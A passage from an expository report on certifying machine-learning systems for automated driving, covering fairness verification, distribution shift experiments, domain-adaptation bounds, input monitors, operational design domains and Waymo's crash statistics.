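Another way to certify fairness is to describe the population mathematically and calculate each group's rate from that description. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) did this in *Quantifying Program Bias* with a tool called FairSquare, which takes a classifier and a *population model*, a small program that generates random people with realistic combinations of features. FairSquare finds regions of inputs where the classifier's decision is known and adds up their probabilities, which gives upper and lower limits on each group's rate. As it adds more regions, the limits tighten until they prove or disprove the fairness property.

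Albarghouthi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict high or low incomes, as if an employer used them to set salaries. They counted a classifier as fair if it gave women high salaries at more than 85% of the rate for men. Of 39 combinations of classifier and population model, their verification tool, FairSquare, proved 21 fair and 11 unfair, and left seven undecided. The largest neural network had only two hidden units.

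The results depended on the population model. One small decision tree was fair under a population model that treated all personal features as independent, but unfair under two models that included correlations found in the data. None of the decision trees used sex as an input, so they would all satisfy Zhang and Sun's definition of individual fairness for sex. Several still failed the group test because other features were correlated with sex.

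Bastani and colleagues' tool, VeriFair, samples people at random from the population model instead of calculating exact volumes. This let them check a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises sketches of dogs. They required its detection rate for sketches from outside the United States to be at least 85% of its rate for American ones. The ratio was about 59%, so the network failed. The check used 28,000 generated sketches and took about ten minutes, with at most a one in ten billion chance of a wrong answer.

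That confidence is possible because sketches are very easy to generate, but it only covers errors from random sampling. As with other simulated tests, someone still has to show that the generated inputs resemble real ones.

Verifiers can also check individual fairness over all inputs, without a population model. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) describes a tool that divides the inputs into regions, simplifies the network in each one and looks for two people who differ only in a protected feature but get different outputs. Zhang and Sun report that the tool certified none of 25 networks, finding such pairs in 19 and failing to decide on the other six.

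Zhang and Sun therefore start with a network that is already provably fair. Such a network is easy to build if accuracy doesn't matter, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is fair by definition. They then train their network with a method that randomises the sensitive features, and prove that the method keeps it fair as it becomes more accurate.

A customer may also want proof from a company that keeps its model secret. In *FairProof* (2024), the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. It can then prove that a fairness certificate for one person's data is correct without revealing the weights.

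### When the population changes

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, calculate how high a model's average loss could become if the population changed by a limited amount. They measure the change by the Hellinger distance ρ, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If only the shares of the groups change, from p_i to q_i, then

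1 − ρ² = Σ √(p_i·q_i)

For example, suppose 3% of pedestrians are children and the detector misses 26% of them, compared with 5% of adults. If ρ is at most 0.1, the share of children can rise to 9.6%, which raises the overall miss rate from 5.6% to 7.0%. This limit is correct, but it applies to the average, and the gap between children and adults is still 21 points. To certify the gap, Kang and colleagues need an error limit for each group and class. If no group's error exceeds ε in any class, the groups' error rates can't differ by more than ε. Here ε would be 26%, so the certified gap would be at most 26 points.

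They tested the method on small networks and six data sets, including records of income, credit and criminal reoffending. For each data set, they compared the certified limit on loss with the losses measured on 30,000 randomly altered populations. The limits were close to the worst measured losses when only the proportions of the groups changed, and looser when the people within each group also changed.

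In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) bound the gap itself. They allow the features of people in each group to change by a limited average distance, but keep the proportions of groups and correct answers fixed. Their certificate could therefore cover a limited change in how pedestrians look, but not an increase in the share of children. They also show that a single measurement isn't enough, because the same model's measured fairness varied widely when they repeatedly drew 1,000 people from the same data set.

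Some fairness criteria need no extra margin for certain changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. If 20% of each group is ill, the test flags 26% of each. If the rate of illness in one group rises to 40%, the test flags 42% of that group, so it no longer satisfies demographic parity. It still satisfies equalised odds because its error rates haven't changed. This assumes that the test's measurements are distributed as before among the sick people in each group, and among the healthy people.

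### Criteria that can't all hold

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that three reasonable fairness criteria for risk scores can all hold exactly only if the predicted outcome is equally common in each group or the predictions are perfect. The first is *calibration*, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second requires people who have the outcome to have the same average score in each group, and the third requires the same for people who don't.

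Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no predictions. If an outcome has frequency p in a group, a share v of positive predictions is correct and the model misses a share m of the real cases, then its false positive rate must be

[p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − v) / v] · (1 − m)

Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another reoffend after release from prison. Suppose also that in both groups, 80% of the people a model flags as likely to reoffend do so, and the model misses 20% of reoffenders. The model then wrongly flags 13.3% of the first group's non-reoffenders but only 5% of the second's. No model can make all three rates equal across the groups unless the groups reoffend equally often or its predictions are perfect. Kang and colleagues avoid this kind of conflict by certifying models on populations where the outcome is equally common in every group, which may not be true of a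 real population.

This conflict matters less for pedestrian detection. Every person in the test is a pedestrian whom the car should detect, so Li and colleagues get the same result from demographic parity and equal opportunity. A false alarm caused by a litter bin can't be assigned to an age or skin-tone group. The team still has to choose whether to measure the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. If a detector misses 0.1% of adults and 2% of children, the difference is less than two percentage points, but the detector misses children 20 times as often.

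### Equal treatment by an unsafe detector

A detector can pass a fairness test by performing about equally badly for every group. At night, the CSP detector in Li and colleagues' study missed 92.2% of people with light skin and 92.4% of people with dark skin. Developers could also narrow the gap in miss rates between children and adults by making the detector worse at finding adults.

A limit on each group's miss rate prevents this and can require less data. If a detector misses none of 183 independent children and none of 183 adults, the exact limits show with 95% confidence that both miss rates are below 2%, so the gap between them must also be below two percentage points. None of the eight detectors in the study came close to this standard for children.

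Both kinds of certificate depend on correct group labels. A miss-rate test needs labels only for the test images, whereas group-wise conformal coverage requires the car to recognise the group on the road. But Li and colleagues' annotators had to judge age and gender from appearance. If 10% of the people labelled as children are really short adults, a true 20-point gap in miss rates between children and adults will look like 18 points. The annotators also labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, so the certificate wouldn't cover children who are far away or half hidden behind a parked car.

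Groups also overlap. A detector could have equal miss rates for children and adults, and for day and night, but still do badly on children at night. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 combinations, each of which needs its own sample. Auditors can check a short list of groups one by one, but *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes strong evidence that searching for unfairness across very large families of groups is computationally hard. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries for audits across several groups, even if the auditor chooses the queries.

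The best reply to these objections is that a certificate makes the developers' choices explicit. A user of UMass's algorithm can enter a rule such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, where FN is the false negative rate. Anyone who reads the rule can see which groups and errors the developers compared and how large a gap they allowed. A regulator could reject the tolerance, ask for a ratio instead of a difference, or demand a separate limit for children at night. A general promise that the detector works equally well for everyone would be much harder to challenge.

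## Experiments on guarantees when conditions change

Fairness certificates, test-set bounds and conformal margins all apply to the distribution their data came from. To see how much this matters, researchers test trained models on data from other sources.

### A rebuilt test set

In an early and influential experiment of this kind, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep conditions the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and crowdworkers checked the labels using the original instructions. The best classifier's error rate rose from 17.1% on the old pictures to 27.8% on the new ones, and all the other models also did worse.

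Chance can't explain the increase, because random variation in a sample of 10,000 is only about one percentage point. Overuse of the old test set is also an unlikely cause. Newer models came from more rounds of tuning against it, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the error rates matched the original ones almost exactly. Selecting different photographs, all correctly labelled, was therefore enough to change the error rate by ten points.

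The old test set had 50,000 pictures, which gives an exact 95% limit of 17.4% on the best classifier's error rate. If the tuning didn't invalidate that limit, it still holds for the old kind of picture. A stricter confidence parameter wouldn't have helped, because δ allows only for bad luck in drawing a sample, not for a change in what the sample is drawn from. Even with δ at one in a million, the limit rises only to 17.9%.

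### Weather, place, sensors and time

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detectors' average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell by 50% to 63% at night, by 19% to 35% in rain and by at most 3% in fog.

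The fog figure is misleading for pedestrians. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather, kept its average score in fog because its scores for buses and lorries rose, and the fog pictures contained only 23 buses. Its miss rate for pedestrians increased from 45% to 55%. Its confidence scores matched the share of correct boxes slightly better at night than in clear daylight, but they do not reflect missed pedestrians, who have no box and therefore no score.

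Weather and darkness may not be the only causes of these losses, because the two collections come from different countries and cameras, and the study has no clear-weather results for the second one. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, avoided part of this problem by photographing the same eight airports by day and by night. A detector trained on real daytime images scored 58.6 out of 100 by day and 15.2 at night. Training with simulated images that included night scenes raised the night score to between 42 and 44. A team that knows which condition to expect can therefore recover much of the loss.

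Moving a driving model to another city changes the roads and traffic rules as well as the images it sees. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard protocol for nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, trains and tests models on both Boston and Singapore, so it doesn't measure how well they transfer to a new city. The paper proposes training on all the Singapore scenes and testing on all the Boston ones instead.

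In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave simulated cars the positions of nearby roads and vehicles directly, rather than through cameras. A driving policy trained in Boston reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios and left the road in 36%, while one trained on Singapore data reached its goal in 55%. Better perception alone would not have fixed the Boston policy's failures, because the cars already had these positions. After practising in a simulator built from Singapore's map, the Boston policy succeeded in over 90% of scenarios.

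In an experiment on sensors, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, added artificial noise to the test images of a runway detector. The share of images with an error rose from 20% without added noise to 32%, 60% and 82% at three levels of noise. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, found that a detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from four other simulators and map services.

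There is less evidence here about changes over years. Recht and colleagues avoided newer photographs because cars and mobile phones had changed in appearance since the original photographs were collected, but they did not measure the effect of those changes.

The table compares some of these errors with exact 95% limits, calculated as if every label were independent.

| Task | Original error | 95% limit | Changed condition | New error |
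|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 17.1% | 17.4% | Rebuilt test set | 27.8% |
| Finding pedestrians | 44.8% | 46.0% | Fog | 54.6% |
| Finding pedestrians | 44.8% | 46.0% | Night | 63.8% |
| Finding runways | 20.2% | 21.7% | Light artificial fog | 24.2% |
| Finding runways | 20.2% | 21.7% | Medium noise | 60.0% |

At night, the pedestrian miss rate rose by 19 percentage points, about 15 times the margin that the limit allows for sampling error. The limits are too low because they assume independent samples, but correcting for this doesn't raise them enough to cover the larger increases in error. The runway test used 2,212 images of only 79 runways. Counting each runway as one observation raises the limit to about 34%, which is above the error rate in light fog but below the rate with medium noise. Collecting more data under the original conditions would only bring the limit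 closer to the error rate under those conditions.

### What unlabelled data can show

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed a theory for carrying a bound over to new conditions. With the definitions in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), their best-known result is that every yes-or-no model h in a class H satisfies

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + d + λ

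- The *old error* is the model's true error in the original conditions, which a test-set bound can limit.
- The *divergence* d compares how often two models disagree on old inputs and on new ones. It is the largest such difference for any pair of models in H.
- The *joint error* λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any single model in H could achieve.

The proof uses the model g that achieves λ. On a new input, h can be wrong only if g is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they can disagree only if at least one is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

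The team can estimate d without knowing any right answers. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. But λ depends on the right answers in the new conditions, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable".

Suppose a network decides from pictures of empty two-way streets whether the car should keep left or right. If the streets look the same in Boston and Singapore, d is zero. But every answer that is right in Boston is wrong in Singapore, which no number of unlabelled pictures would show. So λ is 100%, and a network that is perfect in Boston is always wrong in Singapore.

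The term d is also a problem for large networks. If H is flexible enough to contain two networks that agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every night picture, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous. A smaller class can reduce d, but it may contain no model that does well in both conditions, which increases λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a measure of how much the correct answers differ between the two conditions. This measure is easier to interpret, but estimating it still requires labels from the new conditions.

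A team that has such labels can instead use an ordinary test-set bound, which needs neither d nor λ. If the 829 labelled pedestrians in ACDC's night scenes are independent, they give a 95% limit of about 66.5% on YOLO11m's night-time miss rate.

Another option is to let the network adapt as it drives. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adjust about 0.1% of a driving model's parameters, using the car's own recorded motion as feedback. Under artificial image corruptions, this on average recovered 36% of the lost trajectory accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. But the old test-set bound covers only the network that was tested, so it would not apply to the adjusted one even if conditions returned to normal.

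### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

A *distributionally robust* bound allows for a change in advance. The team chooses a distance ρ and limits the error for every distribution within ρ of the original. The simplest distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The detector is wrong" is one such event, so if the original error is at most ε,

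new error ≤ ε + ρ

| Allowed distance ρ | Starting from a limit of 1% | Starting from a limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10.01% |

A distance of 0.01 doubles the 1% limit but multiplies the 0.01% limit by about a hundred. Strict guarantees therefore lose most of their value after a very small change.

The choice of distance affects how loose the limit on error is. When dusk grows from 2% to 20% of pictures, the dusk-blind detector's error rises from 1% to 10%. The total variation distance is 0.18, so the limit rises to 19%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.3, which gives a limit of about 16%. However, this divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that had zero probability in the old one.

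Total variation also fails for large changes in appearance. Daytime and night pictures have almost nothing in common, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how much the old pictures would have to change to become the new ones. It suits small changes in appearance, but using it also requires a limit on how fast the loss can grow as a picture changes.

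The team has to justify ρ whichever distance it uses. This generally requires some data from the new conditions or similar ones, as with conformal margins for changing conditions.

A *credal set* is a set of possible distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. For example, it could contain every mixture of day, dusk and rain. With labelled data from each condition, group-wise bounds already bound the error for the whole set, because a bound that holds in every condition also holds for any mixture.

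Such a limit is much harder to get when all the data come from one unknown member of the set. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) starts from a classical proof for a finite class of models that includes a perfect one, so training always finds a model with no training errors. As in the zero-failure rule, a bad model is unlikely to get every example right if there are enough examples, so training is unlikely to choose a bad model.

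A model that is perfect under one distribution in a credal set may make mistakes under the distribution that produced the data. The chosen model may then have training errors, and the argument fails. Cuzzolin suggests assuming that every distribution in the set has its own perfect model. This brings the training error back to zero but doesn't limit the chosen model's error under the other distributions. The theorem is only a sketch, with no formula for the bound.

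### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle could also try to recognise when it has left the conditions its guarantee covers. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their runway detector:

- One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a landing approach.
- One rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
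- One is a box monitor of the kind Bensalem and colleagues propose, which rejects internal values unlike those of correct detections.

The results below are for the 2,212 images without added corruption. The last column is the error rate among images the monitor accepts.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
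| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but largely because they rejected so many images. Results on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than before. The image-property monitor rejected 19% of images and did little better than chance, since rejecting 19% at random would catch about 19% of the errors.

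Results on corrupted images depended on the type of corruption. The image-property monitor rejected every image with medium noise, so it caught all the errors but left the system no images to use. With one kind of medium blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images and the monitor caught only 16% of those errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better ones may exist. They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

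A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is usually trained only on familiar ones. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can, in general, get close to the best possible monitor if it has enough familiar examples. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In that case, the best boundary between them depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, and the training data don't contain that information. They also found more restricted settings in which learning is possible, so the result doesn't rule out a useful monitor for a particular task.

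Measured miss rates have a similar limitation. A team can use a test set to bound how often its monitor misses fog or noise, but the bound doesn't apply to kinds of input the team didn't test.

### Can an operational design domain make the assumption checkable?

One response is to specify the operating conditions so precisely that engineers can check whether the data match them. Aircraft landing is well suited to this. The domain in LARD 2.0 covers aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway and within 3 degrees either side of the approach path. It also limits pitch, roll and yaw, and requires good weather and standard runway markings.

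Software can check the numerical limits for every image, and an aircraft can check them in flight. Dario and colleagues ran such a check on the 12,212 training images of an earlier LARD data set, using a similar domain, and found that only 64% were inside it.

Data can satisfy every limit and still be unrepresentative. All five image sources in LARD 2.0 cover the same range of approaches, yet the detector trained on X-Plane images did poorly on images from the other sources. Bougacha and colleagues also chose positions uniformly within the limits, whereas real aircraft usually fly close to the intended path. An error bound calculated from these images would therefore give unusual approaches too much weight.

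Sceptics argue that open roads can't be specified this way. Dario and colleagues observe that developers mostly use machine learning because they can't specify the operating domain well. *Science of Safe AI* similarly calls for control systems that can respond to threats that nobody specified in advance. Excluding heavy rain or fast roads doesn't remove this problem, because new kinds of objects also appear in the remaining conditions.

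The MLEAP Consortium's 2024 *MLEAP Final report*, from the project that tested generalisation bounds for EASA, provides the best evidence on the available tools for showing that a data set is complete and representative. It identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and no tool tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret. The Consortium still found them useful, and recommends using the operational design domain to plan data collection and the trained model's behaviour to find gaps.

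This finding supports the sceptics' view, because the project worked on aviation tasks, some of which are far easier to describe than a city street. An operational design domain makes the assumption checkable for things sensors can measure, such as position, speed and time of day, but not yet for the appearance of a scene or how often each situation occurs. For those, a team needs labelled data from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

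## Road records: what miles driven can show

Road records come from cars in service, so they reflect the conditions in which those cars operate. A crash count also reflects the performance of the whole vehicle, so nobody has to work out how a detector's errors lead to harm. This makes road records the main alternative to proof as a reason to trust an automated car, provided the fleet has driven far enough and there is a fair human record to compare it with.

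### How far is far enough?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

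A real fleet will eventually have deaths, and it takes much longer to show that it has fewer than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the fleet needs about

n = λ·[(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

miles to have an 80% chance of proving itself safer with 95% confidence. The two numbers are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 95% and 80%. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is 11 billion miles. For one that is 5% safer, it is 215 billion, because the difference between the rates is squared. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths and need fewer miles:

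| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They considered even their estimates of the miles required optimistic, because the calculation treats the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

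A much safer fleet could demonstrate its safety in fewer miles. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would need about 580 million miles. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is inaccurate when there are few deaths.

### Waymo's record

When RAND published its estimate, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project is now the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Earlier that year, it reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, but 11 billion would take about another 50 years.

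Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same counties. The human rates come from police records and official mileage estimates, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The table shows the results through June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on those counts, based on the assumptions that crashes are independent and the human rate is known.

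| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

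The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, and they reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. They also reported 91% fewer intersection crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

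Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to test its fatal-crash rate, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of 95% confidence, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's software didn't cause that crash, but a count that ignores fault includes it.

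RAND's national rate isn't quite comparable with a fleet's crash count, because it counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record has to be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate, or an average fleet will look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

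### Disputes over the human benchmark

US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until 2025 they had to include even trivial contacts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 455 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024, or about nine per million miles. That is more than twice the rate at which human drivers appear in police crash records, but those records omit minor contacts, such as scraping a kerb, that drivers don't report. Small samples and mismatched data could make early comparisons badly wrong. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a comparison based on 42 collision reports from California that concluded automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers.

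The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

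These judgements are subjective, and the study is a preprint. But for Waymo's true rate to be as high as the human one, the readers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 more Waymo crashes. Allowing for random variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, so chance doesn't explain it either.

The results for individual cities are less settled. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists crash rates below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable.

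The two benchmarks also differ widely. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than IIHS's figure for police-reported crashes of every kind across the four cities. This is partly because Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy streets, and partly because it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data and may not suit each city.

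Critics also object that many Waymo cars are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. In a sample of more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving automated cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied automated cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This answers the objection well for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

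Streetsblog USA's headline called the human driver a "way too low" bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Some comparisons use stricter benchmarks. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for the newest human-driven cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, almost the same reductions as against all drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco with professional ride-hail drivers and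 found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile.

The precision of a sample depends on how many crashes it contains, and hardly at all on its share of all driving. The common objection that Waymo has driven too small a share is therefore mistaken. The Verge Today quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US pressure group, as saying that Waymo has covered only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year. The small share matters only because it leaves out so many kinds of road and weather.

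Jang's main analysis doesn't use mileage, so it could include every US operator. It compares the types of crashes that occurred, not how often they occurred. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other vehicle. These figures can't show that a fleet crashes less often, but they agree with the pattern in Waymo's data. A language model classified the crash reports with about 74% accuracy, though its errors made the single-vehicle result look weaker than it was.

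### New cities and new software

Waymo's table for Atlanta lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta record alone is very weak evidence about serious injuries. The case for safety in a new city rests at first on the assumption that the car will drive as it did elsewhere. That assumption failed when researchers moved a simulated driving policy from Boston to Singapore.

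Early figures can also understate a system's safety. IIHS found no improvement in Austin up to 2024, but by June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The record doesn't show how safe Waymo is in snow or on freeways, because none of the five cities gets much snow and Waymo still has too few freeway miles to compare.

Software changes are harder to deal with, because different versions of the software drove the miles in the fleet's record. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that researchers have long pooled different versions of technologies such as automatic braking. That argument justifies pooling to judge whether the programme as a whole has prevented injuries, but not to judge whether the version on the road today is safe.

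Suppose Waymo installed a release that was no better than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes, and drove it 4 million miles a week for eight weeks. It would cause about seven serious crashes, where earlier releases would probably have caused none. But adding those crashes to the existing record would lower the overall reduction in serious crashes only from 95% to 85%, which would still look excellent. Separate figures for each release would reveal the problem. They would also be precise enough to be useful for injuries of any kind, since eight weeks of driving would produce about 120 injury crashes at the human rate and about 21 at Waymo's usual rate. No release will stay in service long enough to produce useful figures for deaths.

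Shared software also weakens the assumption that crashes are independent. A bad update reaches every car in the fleet, whereas a drunk driver endangers only the people nearby, so a fleet's long good record can end abruptly.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times. Several of these violations came after a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall in December. The fault seems to have outlasted the recall. In a November 2026 podcast episode, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, criticised Waymo for repeated school-bus mistakes and linked to a report that NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's cars were still ignoring the buses'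 stop signs.

Waymo's record in Austin included no crash with a serious injury over the period to June 2026. This is consistent with its cars passing buses, because passing a bus is not a crash. Crash statistics would show the fault only after a car had hit somebody.

An average error bound would probably have missed it too. If a car meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 2,000 and wrongly passes 5% of them, the fault affects one trip in 40,000. A test of 10,000 random trips would contain about five such buses and would most likely show no failure. A robustness certificate would not have helped either, because it would show only that the car responds in the same way to nearly identical pictures. A car can also pass a bus while keeping every safe distance that a model such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires, if no child is in the road yet.

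A group-wise bound would have caught the fault if someone had listed stopped school buses as a group, which was easy to foresee because traffic law already has separate rules for them. If the failure rate is 5%, 59 independent encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a team can stage those on a closed road. The team would have to repeat the test for each new release.

Engineers could also have written a formal rule that the car must stop for a bus ahead with its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the arm is withdrawn. They could then have checked the planner against that rule in simulation, or had a monitor enforce it on the road. This would work well if the car recognised the bus but wrongly decided to go around it. If the car failed to detect the stop arm, the rule would never apply, and only tests of perception would reveal the fault. So all the formal methods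 that could have helped require somebody to identify the situation first, and once somebody had, a few dozen ordinary tests would also have found the fault.

### Tesla's figures in Europe

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise at all times, so any crash record for it measures the software and the driver together. The Netherlands approved it in April 2026, and seven other EU countries had followed by October, ahead of an EU-wide vote.

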